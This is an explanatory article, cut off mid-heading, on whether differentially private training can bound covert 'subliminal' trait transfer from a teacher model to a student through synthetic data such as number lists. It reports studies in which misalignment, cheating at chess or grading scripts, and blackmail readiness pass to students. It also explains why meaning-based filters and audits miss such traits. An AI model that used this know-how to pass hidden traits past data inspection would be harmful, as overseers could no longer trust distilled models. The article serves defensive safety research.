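# Can Differential Privacy Limit Covert Trait Transfer Through Synthetic Training Data?

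## What is covert trait transfer, and why look to differential privacy for a limit?

Covert trait transfer happens when one AI model passes a disposition to another through training data that shows little or no sign of it. Researchers have observed it mainly when one language model learns from text that another has written. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that caps how much the result of a computation can depend on any one part of the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. The mathematics doesn't require the data to be about people, so differential privacy is also a candidate for limiting what one model can pick up from another.

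Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it to get a smaller, cheaper model with much of a larger one's ability, to pass on a particular skill, or to avoid writing training text by hand. A trait is a measurable disposition, such as how often a model names cats as its favourite animal or gives harmful advice.

A developer who distils a model wants the teacher's skills but not necessarily its traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. Subliminal learning remains the best-studied case of covert trait transfer.

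### The standard experiment

Other groups have since repeated Cloud and colleagues' number-list experiment with small variations. The experimenter starts with a single base model and turns it into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every input. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

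The teacher then continues lists of numbers. A typical request gives it 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits, with nothing else in the reply (Feng, Springer and colleagues, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026). In that paper, the owl-loving teacher's answer began 654, 823, 571. A filter discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining pairs of request and reply (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026), while Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used 100,000 (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026).

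The student begins as a fresh copy of the same base model, without the system prompt. Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's numbers more probable. The training data never contains the prompt or any mention of animals. The experimenter then asks the student what it likes. Blank and colleagues asked 50 free-form questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and measured the share of answers that expressed the trait.

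That share depends heavily on the training settings. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while another, which had far more freedom to change its weights, did so 3% of the time. The effect also extends beyond animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on number lists from this teacher, using both the numbers and the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names.

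Questions about animals do not always measure a student's preferences. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, against 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. This suggests that the cat students had mostly acquired the topic rather than the preference. The results for the colour crimson were different, as students of teachers told to hate it named it as their favourite only 3% of the time, against 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers. Answers also depend on the form of the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen", the name of the base model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. A bound on a trait is therefore only as meaningful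 as the measurement it is based on, unless it covers every measurement at once.

The base model also matters. Dubiński and colleagues found that data that transferred a trait well within one model family did not transfer it to a model from a different family. However, researchers have reported transfer between different base models, and Feng and colleagues say its cause is disputed.

### What the theorem establishes

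Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains the effect: if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Gradient descent is the basic procedure of training. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

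The core of the argument is a short piece of algebra, which Zhang and Chen set out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and Madl in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026). Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and let Δ be the teacher's displacement, so that the teacher sits at θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever inputs the training uses. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference then moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's displacement is

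Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

and a squared length cannot be negative. It is zero only when JΔ is zero, which means that the outputs in question do not register the teacher's change at all. Madl's version also covers training against the teacher's full probabilities. A further matrix then enters between Jᵀ and J, but it cannot make the result negative. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the inputs mean, so number lists and random noise qualify as well as prose does.

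The theorem's conditions are strict, and restatements sometimes omit one. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that a small step "necessarily moves the student towards the teacher", which leaves out the case of zero overlap. Madl includes that case, stating that the step either moves the student toward the teacher or is orthogonal to that direction. The theorem also treats the teacher as the product of a single gradient step, an idealisation that Li, Ying and colleagues point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The argument needs this assumption to get from a claim about weights to a claim about traits. If the teacher acquired its trait by one step down some loss (a measure of error), then Δ points in a direction that lowers this loss, and a student step that overlaps with Δ lowers it too. After thousands of steps, the teacher's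 total displacement may no longer point in such a direction.

A system prompt does not change a teacher's weights, so the teacher's Δ is zero and the theorem as stated does not cover the usual number-list experiment. Cloud and colleagues also obtained transfer from fine-tuned teachers, and the theorem comes closer to describing those experiments. Blank and colleagues explain transfer from prompted teachers differently. They find that a system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated its lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

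The theorem covers only the first step of training. Each later step starts from different weights, where J has changed. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the alignment through a whole training run in a toy version of the experiment, also by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match three spare outputs of the teacher, which have no connection to any digit, on images of pure noise. Over 100 runs, the students reached 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%. The gradients of the student's training and the digit task pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but the alignment was very weak. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions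 and 0 means unrelated ones. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, which shows that a very faint bias can carry a trait if it persists.

No one has proved persistence in general. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to a teacher that takes many steps and find that a favourable term survives, alongside terms from other training examples that break the symmetry of the one-step case. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a conditional theorem for many steps. It adds up the trait signal along the path that training took and, separately, everything else that pushed the student along the trait direction. If the total signal exceeds the size of the other total, the student ends up with more of the trait. Checking this condition requires knowing the path.

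The theorem also establishes only whether transfer can happen, not how much, as Madl notes. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, a student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved farther from their shared starting point, because the one-step analysis no longer holds when the teacher is far away. Nor does the theorem provide a safety guarantee, since it rules out a first step away from the teacher, while a guarantee would have to rule out a large movement toward it.

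### Why filtering for meaning gives no assurance

Inspecting the data and removing whatever carries the trait is difficult with number lists, because they have no readable meaning. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait either by using other language models as judges or by showing the lists to a model as examples in its input. Shuffling the numbers within each reply, however, eliminated the effect, although every number was still there. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share. If the signal depended on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives and so prompting more nines, the noise should have obscured it. Instead, transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another, which suggests that accidental features of the shared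 weights account for much of the transfer.

The trait is still in the data and can be detected with the right method. Hu and colleagues prove a simple version of this for prompted teachers. They keep the base model's weights fixed and look for the system prompt that makes the teacher's lists most probable. A candidate prompt's expected loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the outputs under the true prompt and under the candidate. The divergence is zero for the true prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other. Their search method recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven of the eight earlier methods they tested never did. Detection is therefore possible, at least for someone who has the base model and is dealing with a prompted teacher, but a search that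 usually succeeds can still miss a trait, so finding nothing does not guarantee that the data is clean.

Filters do not work much better on ordinary prose. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to misbehave in one narrow domain answered harmless prompts from other domains. Another language model then screened the answers, using stricter alignment thresholds than those in the final evaluation. Students trained on the answers that passed still became misaligned to some degree. Madl removed a single target word, the name of a commercial entity, from the training objective. The student's probability for the word still rose to 0.40 on average, because the teacher had also raised the probability of neighbouring words, and learning these raised the target's probability too.

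Something similar turns up outside the laboratory set-up. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models acquire in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping certain small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove these traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations that Engels and Nanda consider, so this evidence is only suggestive.

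A filter also checks data in isolation, but the effect of data depends on what else is in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each preceded by an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training, so an auditor who tested the bad examples alone would have passed them. When clean examples made up four fifths of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

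Several defences change the training process instead. One masks the positions in the data that carry most of the signal, another adds the trait-inducing prompt to the training examples, and a third removes the trait's vector from the student. Egan and colleagues object that all of these require the developer to know the trait beforehand, and that the worrying traits are the ones nobody thought to test for. Their own method doesn't need that knowledge, but it assumes that the teacher imprints the trait more evenly across datasets than it imprints any skill. Ideally, a limit would need no knowledge of the trait and no assumption about how the data encodes it.

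### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a limit of that type. It is a property of an algorithm and not of a dataset. Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a result; here M is a training procedure and the result is a trained model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if changing one privacy unit turns one into the other. The algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

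Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so no kind of result can be much more likely with one dataset than with its neighbour.

Epsilon sets the permitted ratio. At ε = 0.1 the probability of any result can grow by about 10%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000, which on its own excludes very little. Delta is a small extra allowance of probability that covers rare results for which the ratio fails. Smaller values of epsilon and delta give a stronger guarantee. The definition covers every pair of neighbours, including pairs chosen by an adversary, and does not depend on what the data means. Practitioners mostly train neural networks this way with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that clips each example's gradient, adds random noise to the sum and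 tracks the total guarantee over all steps.

The privacy unit is the data that may differ between two neighbouring datasets, and whoever applies the guarantee has to choose it. It can be one training example, all the examples from one contributor, or everything that came from one teacher. The same ε gives a very different guarantee depending on this choice. For example, a hospital that applies it to single records guarantees little protection to a patient who has fifty records.

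The definition is useful against traits that nobody has named in advance, because anything computed from a differentially private result without using the data again has the same guarantee, with the same ε and δ. This property is called post-processing. To prove it, let g be any function of the trained model, and T any set of values of g. The value g(M(D)) lies in T exactly when M(D) lies in the set of models that g maps into T, and the inequality already covers that set. If g makes random choices of its own, the inequality still holds after averaging over them. The guarantee therefore extends to the model's answer about its favourite animal, to its score on a test of harmful advice that nobody has written yet, and to the behaviour of a further model trained on its outputs.

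### The question, stated exactly

A limit on transfer needs a baseline. The untrained base model is a poor one, because fine-tuning on any number lists can shift a model's behaviour. A better baseline is a matched control student, trained in the same way on data from the same teacher without the trait. Dubiński and colleagues built such a control for a teacher that they had trained to count letters. They used the same 11,000 prompts, settings and random seed for the student and the control, and changed only which model wrote the answers. The base model counted correctly 27.3% of the time, the control 26.6% and the student 44.1%, so 17.5 percentage points are due to the teacher's training. The choice of baseline made more difference in their experiment with a teacher that cheats at chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and the base model in 10.9%, but no control did so in more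 than 7.3%, so comparing the students with the base model would have understated the transfer.

Now suppose that the training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and that the student's dataset and the control's dataset count as neighbours. Measure the trait on a scale from 0 to 1, and write p for the student's expected score and q for the control's, each averaged over the randomness of training. The definition and post-processing together give

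p ≤ e^ε · q + δ

and, from the same inequality applied to the absence of the trait,

p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − q − δ).

Whichever bound is lower applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the control names cats 8% of the time and δ is negligible. The student's expected rate can then be at most 8.8% at ε = 0.1, 22% at ε = 1, and 95% at ε = 3, and the last of these is almost no limit. Because p and q are averages, a single student's rate may be well above the limit. Rates can vary widely between runs. The three students in the French experiment of Dubiński and colleagues ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

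The bound holds for every measurement of the model, including measurements of skills we want the student to learn. If we measure letter-counting accuracy instead of the trait, the same two lines limit what the student can learn about counting from this teacher as opposed to the control's.

The question is whether we can find a bound, known before training and valid for any trait, on the difference between a student and its matched control, and whether that bound can be small while the student still learns something useful. Much depends on whether the two datasets are neighbours, meaning that they differ in only one privacy unit. They are neighbours if the unit is everything from one teacher. If the unit is a single example, as is common, they are about as far apart as two datasets of equal size can be, because the teacher wrote every reply in one dataset with the trait and every reply in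 the other without it.

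## How does DP-SGD limit what one training example can do?

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the version of DP-SGD that most later work analyses. Clipping each example's gradient limits how much that example can add to the sum of the gradients, so the added noise only has to hide a contribution of known maximum size.

### The algorithm

Before training, the developer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise scale σ, a sampling probability q, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. With N training examples, the expected batch size is L = qN. Each step of training then runs as follows:

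1. Draw a batch by including each of the N examples with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
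6. Divide the result by L.
7. Move the weights by η times this noisy average, in the opposite direction.

The last line can use any other gradient-based optimiser, because the privacy guarantee already holds for the noisy average. After the final step, a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε and δ from q, σ and T, without using the data or the trained model.

### One update in numbers

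Consider a model with only two weights, and let C = 1, σ = 1 and L = 3. Suppose that three examples enter the batch:

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Third | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, −0.6). If the noise happens to be (−0.6, 1.2), the noisy sum is (0.3, 0.6) and the noisy average is (0.1, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights move by (−0.05, −0.1). The noise has reversed the sign of the second coordinate, which is unsurprising in a batch of three. In a batch of 3,000, the same noise would be divided by 3,000 instead of 3, so it would change the average much less.

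If we leave out the first example, the sum before noise becomes (0.3, −1.4), a change of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. No example can move the sum further than C. Without clipping, this example would have moved it by 5, and one with a gradient of length 500 would have moved it by 500. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so no fixed amount of noise could hide every possible example. Clipping only the batch average, as ordinary training often does, would not solve this efficiently, because one huge gradient could still determine the average's direction.

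We can also calculate how well the noise hides the first example. The noisy sum (0.3, 0.6) lies at a squared distance of 1.8 from the true sum with the example and 4.0 from the true sum without it. Under normally distributed noise with σ = 1, this result is e^((4.0 − 1.8)/2) = e^1.1, or about 3.0, times as likely with the example as without it. The exponent, 1.1, is the privacy loss of this result. The privacy loss varies with the noise. For a contribution of full length C, it is normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.

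A normal distribution is unbounded, so no finite ε covers every result, and the guarantee needs δ to account for the rest. A larger ε leaves fewer results uncovered, which permits a smaller δ. A single Gaussian step therefore satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, as Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy*.

The usual analysis covers adding or removing an example, but a matched control replaces the example with a different one. Replacement can change the sum of clipped gradients by up to 2C, since the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. An (ε, δ) guarantee for removal implies a (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) guarantee for replacement, so a comparison between a student and its control has to use this weaker guarantee.

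### Why random batches strengthen the guarantee

The calculation above took for granted that the first example was in the batch. Suppose instead that the dataset has 10,000 number lists and that q = 0.01, which gives batches of about 100. Any one list is then absent from 99% of batches. Someone who sees the noisy sum but not the membership of the batch has to allow for both possibilities. If we hold the other examples fixed, the ratio of 3.0 becomes

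0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 1.02

and the privacy loss falls from 1.1 to about 0.02. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling. When ε is at most 1, it turns a step that is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in the batch into one that is roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the whole dataset. It depends on the membership of each batch staying secret.

Even with amplification, the example can still do harm over a whole run, because each list enters about 100 batches in 10,000 steps. The accountant has to add up what all of those batches could reveal.

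### Privacy accounting

The simplest rule is to add the epsilons and the deltas. If each of 10,000 steps has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the total is ε = 100, which is useless. Privacy losses partly cancel, however, since noise that makes an example look present at one step may make it look absent at another. The advanced composition theorem, which Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, restate, takes advantage of this. For k steps with the same ε and with δ = 0, the total is

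ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

at a final delta of δ′, which the developer may choose. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the 10,000 steps now come to about 5.8 instead of 100.

That theorem uses only the ε and δ of each step. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian and the batches are random. It calculates averages of exponentials of the privacy loss, adds their logarithms across steps, and converts the total into ε and δ only at the end. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26, while the older composition theorem gave 9.34. The lower figure comes from a better proof about the same algorithm with the same noise.

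Mironov generalised this method as Rényi differential privacy, which bounds a family of divergences between the results on neighbouring datasets. Each divergence has an order α, and a higher order gives more weight to rare, large privacy losses. If every example took part in every step, k Gaussian steps would have a divergence of at most kα/(2σ²). To convert this bound to ε, one adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) and picks the α that gives the smallest total. The resulting ε is a valid upper limit, but the conversion makes it somewhat loose.

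Gaussian differential privacy replaces ε and δ with a single number, μ. A procedure is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its result is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. One step of DP-SGD on the full dataset has μ = 1/σ. Two steps with values μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined μ of √(μ₁² + μ₂²) (*Identification, Amplification and Measurement*, 2022), so four identical steps together have twice the μ of one.

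Random batches complicate this, because a step that uses them is not exactly Gaussian. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a central limit theorem under which many very private steps come to behave like a single Gaussian one. For DP-SGD the resulting approximation is

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With the settings that gave Abadi and colleagues an ε of 1.26, this formula gives μ ≈ 0.25, or an ε of about 0.9. In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), the approximation allowed a digit classifier to be trained with σ = 1.06, while the moments accountant required σ = 1.3 for the same stated guarantee. But Gopi and colleagues found that the approximation can give an ε well below the true one, in which case the developer adds too little noise.

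Numerical accountants avoid both problems. They represent the distribution of one step's privacy loss on a fine grid, then use a fast method for adding independent random quantities to compute the distribution of the total loss over all steps. Gopi and colleagues' version gives upper and lower bounds on ε that are nearly equal. It requires a known worst-case pair of distributions for each step, which random batch sampling, as in line 1 of the algorithm, provides.

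The methods can give very different values of ε when there is little noise. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, used σ = 0.5, T = 10,000, q = 1/10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The Rényi accountant gave an ε of 3.43 and the numerical one gave 1.96. The central limit formula gives about 0.3 for the same settings, which is far too low. It fails here because each example takes part in only about one step, so its privacy loss comes from one large contribution rather than many small ones.

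### What the guarantee means for behaviour

When the privacy unit is one example, the limit p ≤ e^ε · q + δ and its counterpart for high scores restrict how far that example can move a model's mean score. Here p is the mean score after training on one dataset, and q is the mean after training on a neighbouring dataset that differs only in that example. The definition of differential privacy covers only probabilities, but both limits hold for any score between 0 and 1. This is because the mean score equals the probability that the score exceeds a threshold t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the definition limits that probability for every t.

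The table below shows the highest mean score that these limits allow, given the mean on the neighbouring dataset and ignoring δ. The last column is for a real training run whose developers reported ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analysed this run with a numerical accountant and found that it satisfies μ = 1.57. The percentages are calculated from the formulas, not measured on any model.

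| Mean score on the neighbouring dataset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | μ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | over 99.9% | 94% |

At ε = 8, the limit rules out almost no change in a behaviour's probability unless the behaviour is very rare to begin with. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) gives the largest change that a guarantee allows across all starting probabilities. When δ = 0, this maximum is tanh(ε/2), or 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 99.9 at ε = 8. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the maximum is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or 57 points for the run with μ = 1.57.

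The last two columns differ so much because a single pair of ε and δ discards most of the accountant's information about the training procedure. Many procedures satisfy ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, including some that are much less private than DP-SGD, and the limit has to hold for all of them. Gomez and colleagues make the same point about an attacker who tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. If the attacker wrongly says yes 10% of the time, the full analysis limits correct detection to 61%, while the single pair would allow 99.95%. The 61% also appears in the table because the attacker's verdict is another score between 0 and 1. For a limit on traits, it's better to report μ or the full curve than one value of ε. The μ should come from a numerical accountant rather than the central limit formula. Gomez and colleagues find that such a μ describes DP-SGD almost perfectly when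 σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps.

The score must have an upper and a lower limit. A model's probability of answering "cat" qualifies, but the logarithm of that probability does not, because it has no lower limit. Che and colleagues construct a case in which the mean of an unbounded score changes by an arbitrarily large amount while ε stays fixed. Cutting the score off at a maximum M limits the change in its mean to M · tanh(ε/2).

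These figures are worst cases for a change in one example, and a single number list among 10,000 would probably have far less effect. The guarantee is much weaker for a student and its matched control, because their training data differ in every list.

### Random sampling in the proofs, shuffling in practice

The accountants described above assume that every example enters every batch independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order. Poisson batches vary in size, which slows down modern hardware, and drawing them requires random access to a dataset that may not fit in memory. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many developers have since also trained on shuffled data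 but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

Shuffling can have a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. In the run with σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling, but Chua and colleagues proved that it is above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives about 11.0, so shuffling provided almost no amplification. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε was below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

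Their proof uses a simple dataset in which each example contributes a single number. Every example contributes −1 except the one under test, which contributes +1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. With shuffling, every batch has exactly b examples, so every batch without the test example sums to −b before noise. The test example's batch sums to −b + 2 if the example is present and −b + 1 if it is not, so it tends to stand out when there is little noise. An observer can then use the other examples' contributions to tell which batch to look at, which removes the secrecy that amplification depends on. With Poisson sampling, the other examples in a batch reveal nothing about whether the test example was drawn.

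A real dataset may leak less than this worst case, but a guarantee has to cover it. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) ran audits, which estimate ε by attacking trained models, and found that shuffled training leaked up to four times the reported guarantee. Shuffling can be more private than Poisson sampling in some cases. Chua and colleagues show that it needs a smaller δ when ε is sufficiently large, but developers can't count on this at the values of ε they want to report.

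One remedy is to use the Poisson sampling that the proofs assume. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set a maximum batch size that Poisson sampling rarely exceeds, randomly drop any surplus examples and pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples. The hardware then processes batches of constant size, and a small correction to the analysis accounts for the dropped examples. At the same noise scale, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on shuffled data.

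Another option is random allocation, which assigns each example to a fixed number of steps chosen at random. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, provide a fast numerical accountant for it. They report that, for Gaussian noise, random allocation gives slightly better guarantees than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings with the same noise and expected batch size. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, prove that some Rényi guarantees for Poisson sampling carry over exactly to random allocation when an example is removed, but that substituting the Poisson distributions into a numerical accountant for random allocation is unsound. No one yet has a tight accounting method for ordinary shuffling.

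## Does a guarantee about single examples cover a trait spread through the whole dataset?

Differential privacy usually takes one example as the privacy unit, and in that form it is designed to let a model learn whatever the examples have in common. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the aim as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". Its example is a medical database that shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so differential privacy does not count this effect as a leak.

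A teacher's trait is like the link between smoking and cancer, which a large study can still find without any one patient's record. The same teacher wrote all 10,000 number lists, so its trait can leave a pattern in every one of them. A student that never saw one particular list can still learn the pattern from the other 9,999.

A trait can transfer even under a strong guarantee for each example. In an invented case, 55% of a cat-loving teacher's lists start with an odd number, compared with 50% of the control teacher's. A very artificial training procedure counts the odd starts among 10,000 lists, adds noise to their share, and makes the student love cats if the noisy share is above 52.5%. As Vadhan (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, noise of about 1/(εn) is enough to hide one example's effect on a share calculated from n examples. At ε = 0.1, this noise is about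 0.1 percentage points, less than the roughly 0.5 points by which the share already varies between sets of 10,000 lists. The procedure would transfer the trait almost every time, even though it guarantees ε = 0.1 for every list. Any limit on a shared trait therefore has to account for how many examples carry it.

### Group privacy

A guarantee for one example implies a weaker one for several examples changed together, known as group privacy. In Vadhan's version, if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the datasets D and D′ differ in k examples, then

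Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + k · e^(kε) · δ.

The proof involves changing the examples one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability by up to e^ε and add up to δ, and later changes also multiply the δ terms added by earlier ones.

Here k counts replacements. A student and its matched control share their prompts, so each replacement replaces a reply from the teacher that has the trait with the control teacher's reply to the same prompt. Identical replies don't count. Developers usually report ε for adding or removing an example rather than replacing one, as Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*. A developer who uses that convention has to halve the values of ε and μ below.

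Suppose control students show the trait 3% of the time. The table gives the highest rate the guarantee allows for students of the teacher with the trait. The middle column ignores δ. The last column is for a procedure that satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.27, which corresponds to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. All the percentages are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Replies replaced | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at μ = 0.27 |
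|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 60% | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 21% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, the limit e^(kε) · 3% reaches 60% at three replacements. At four it would be 164%, and a limit above 100% excludes nothing, so the formula gives no protection from there on. The 98% comes from the corresponding limit for high scores, which also excludes very little.

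The δ term weakens the guarantee further. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the term k · e^(kε) · δ exceeds 1 when k is ten. Vadhan points out that a guarantee with δ above zero is empty once k exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. When δ is zero, some guarantee survives even if every example changes, but at ordinary values of ε it ensures little more than that no possible result becomes impossible.

Gaussian differential privacy avoids the δ term. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* contains a proof that a μ-GDP procedure is kμ-GDP for groups of k examples. The resulting limit, which also appears in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), is

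Φ⁻¹(p) ≤ Φ⁻¹(q) + kμ,

where p is the student's rate, q is the control's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. This is where the last column of the table comes from. The limit lasts longer than the one from ε alone, but it is useless by 20 replacements.

The usual experiment replaces thousands of replies. The control shows the trait 3% of the time, so to keep the rate under 30%, kε can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, where k is the number of replies that differ. If all 10,000 differ, ε can be at most about 0.00023, and δ must be below 10⁻⁷ for its term to add less than one percentage point. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the limit comes from the distance between 3% and 30% on the normal curve, which lie at −1.88 and −0.52. Dividing that gap of 1.36 by 10,000 replacements gives a maximum μ of about 0.00014.

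No practical run of DP-SGD comes close to these values. With batches of about 100 examples and 1,000 steps, the central limit formula gives a noise scale σ of about 4,700, after allowing for replacement, compared with σ = 4 in the example from Abadi and colleagues. The clipped gradients of 100 examples add up to a vector of length at most 100C, where C is the clipping norm, while the noise in each coordinate would typically be around 4,700C.

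Vadhan remarks that differential privacy is no longer useful when ε is below 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. At that value, the probability of any result differs by a factor of at most e between any two datasets of this size, so the procedure can learn almost nothing from its data. The ε needed to limit the trait is only about twice as large, and it limits skills as much as traits.

A better proof would not strengthen the guarantee for groups much. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives a group bound for a closely related definition and shows that the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise to a result, reaches it exactly. The worst case occurs when all k examples push the result in the same direction by the full permitted amount. Examples that share a trait could come near this case, depending on how much of each clipped gradient points along the trait's direction.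 A developer could treat everything from one teacher as a single privacy unit, but the model could then learn much from the dataset only if that teacher supplied a small share of it.

### Transfer grows with the number of examples

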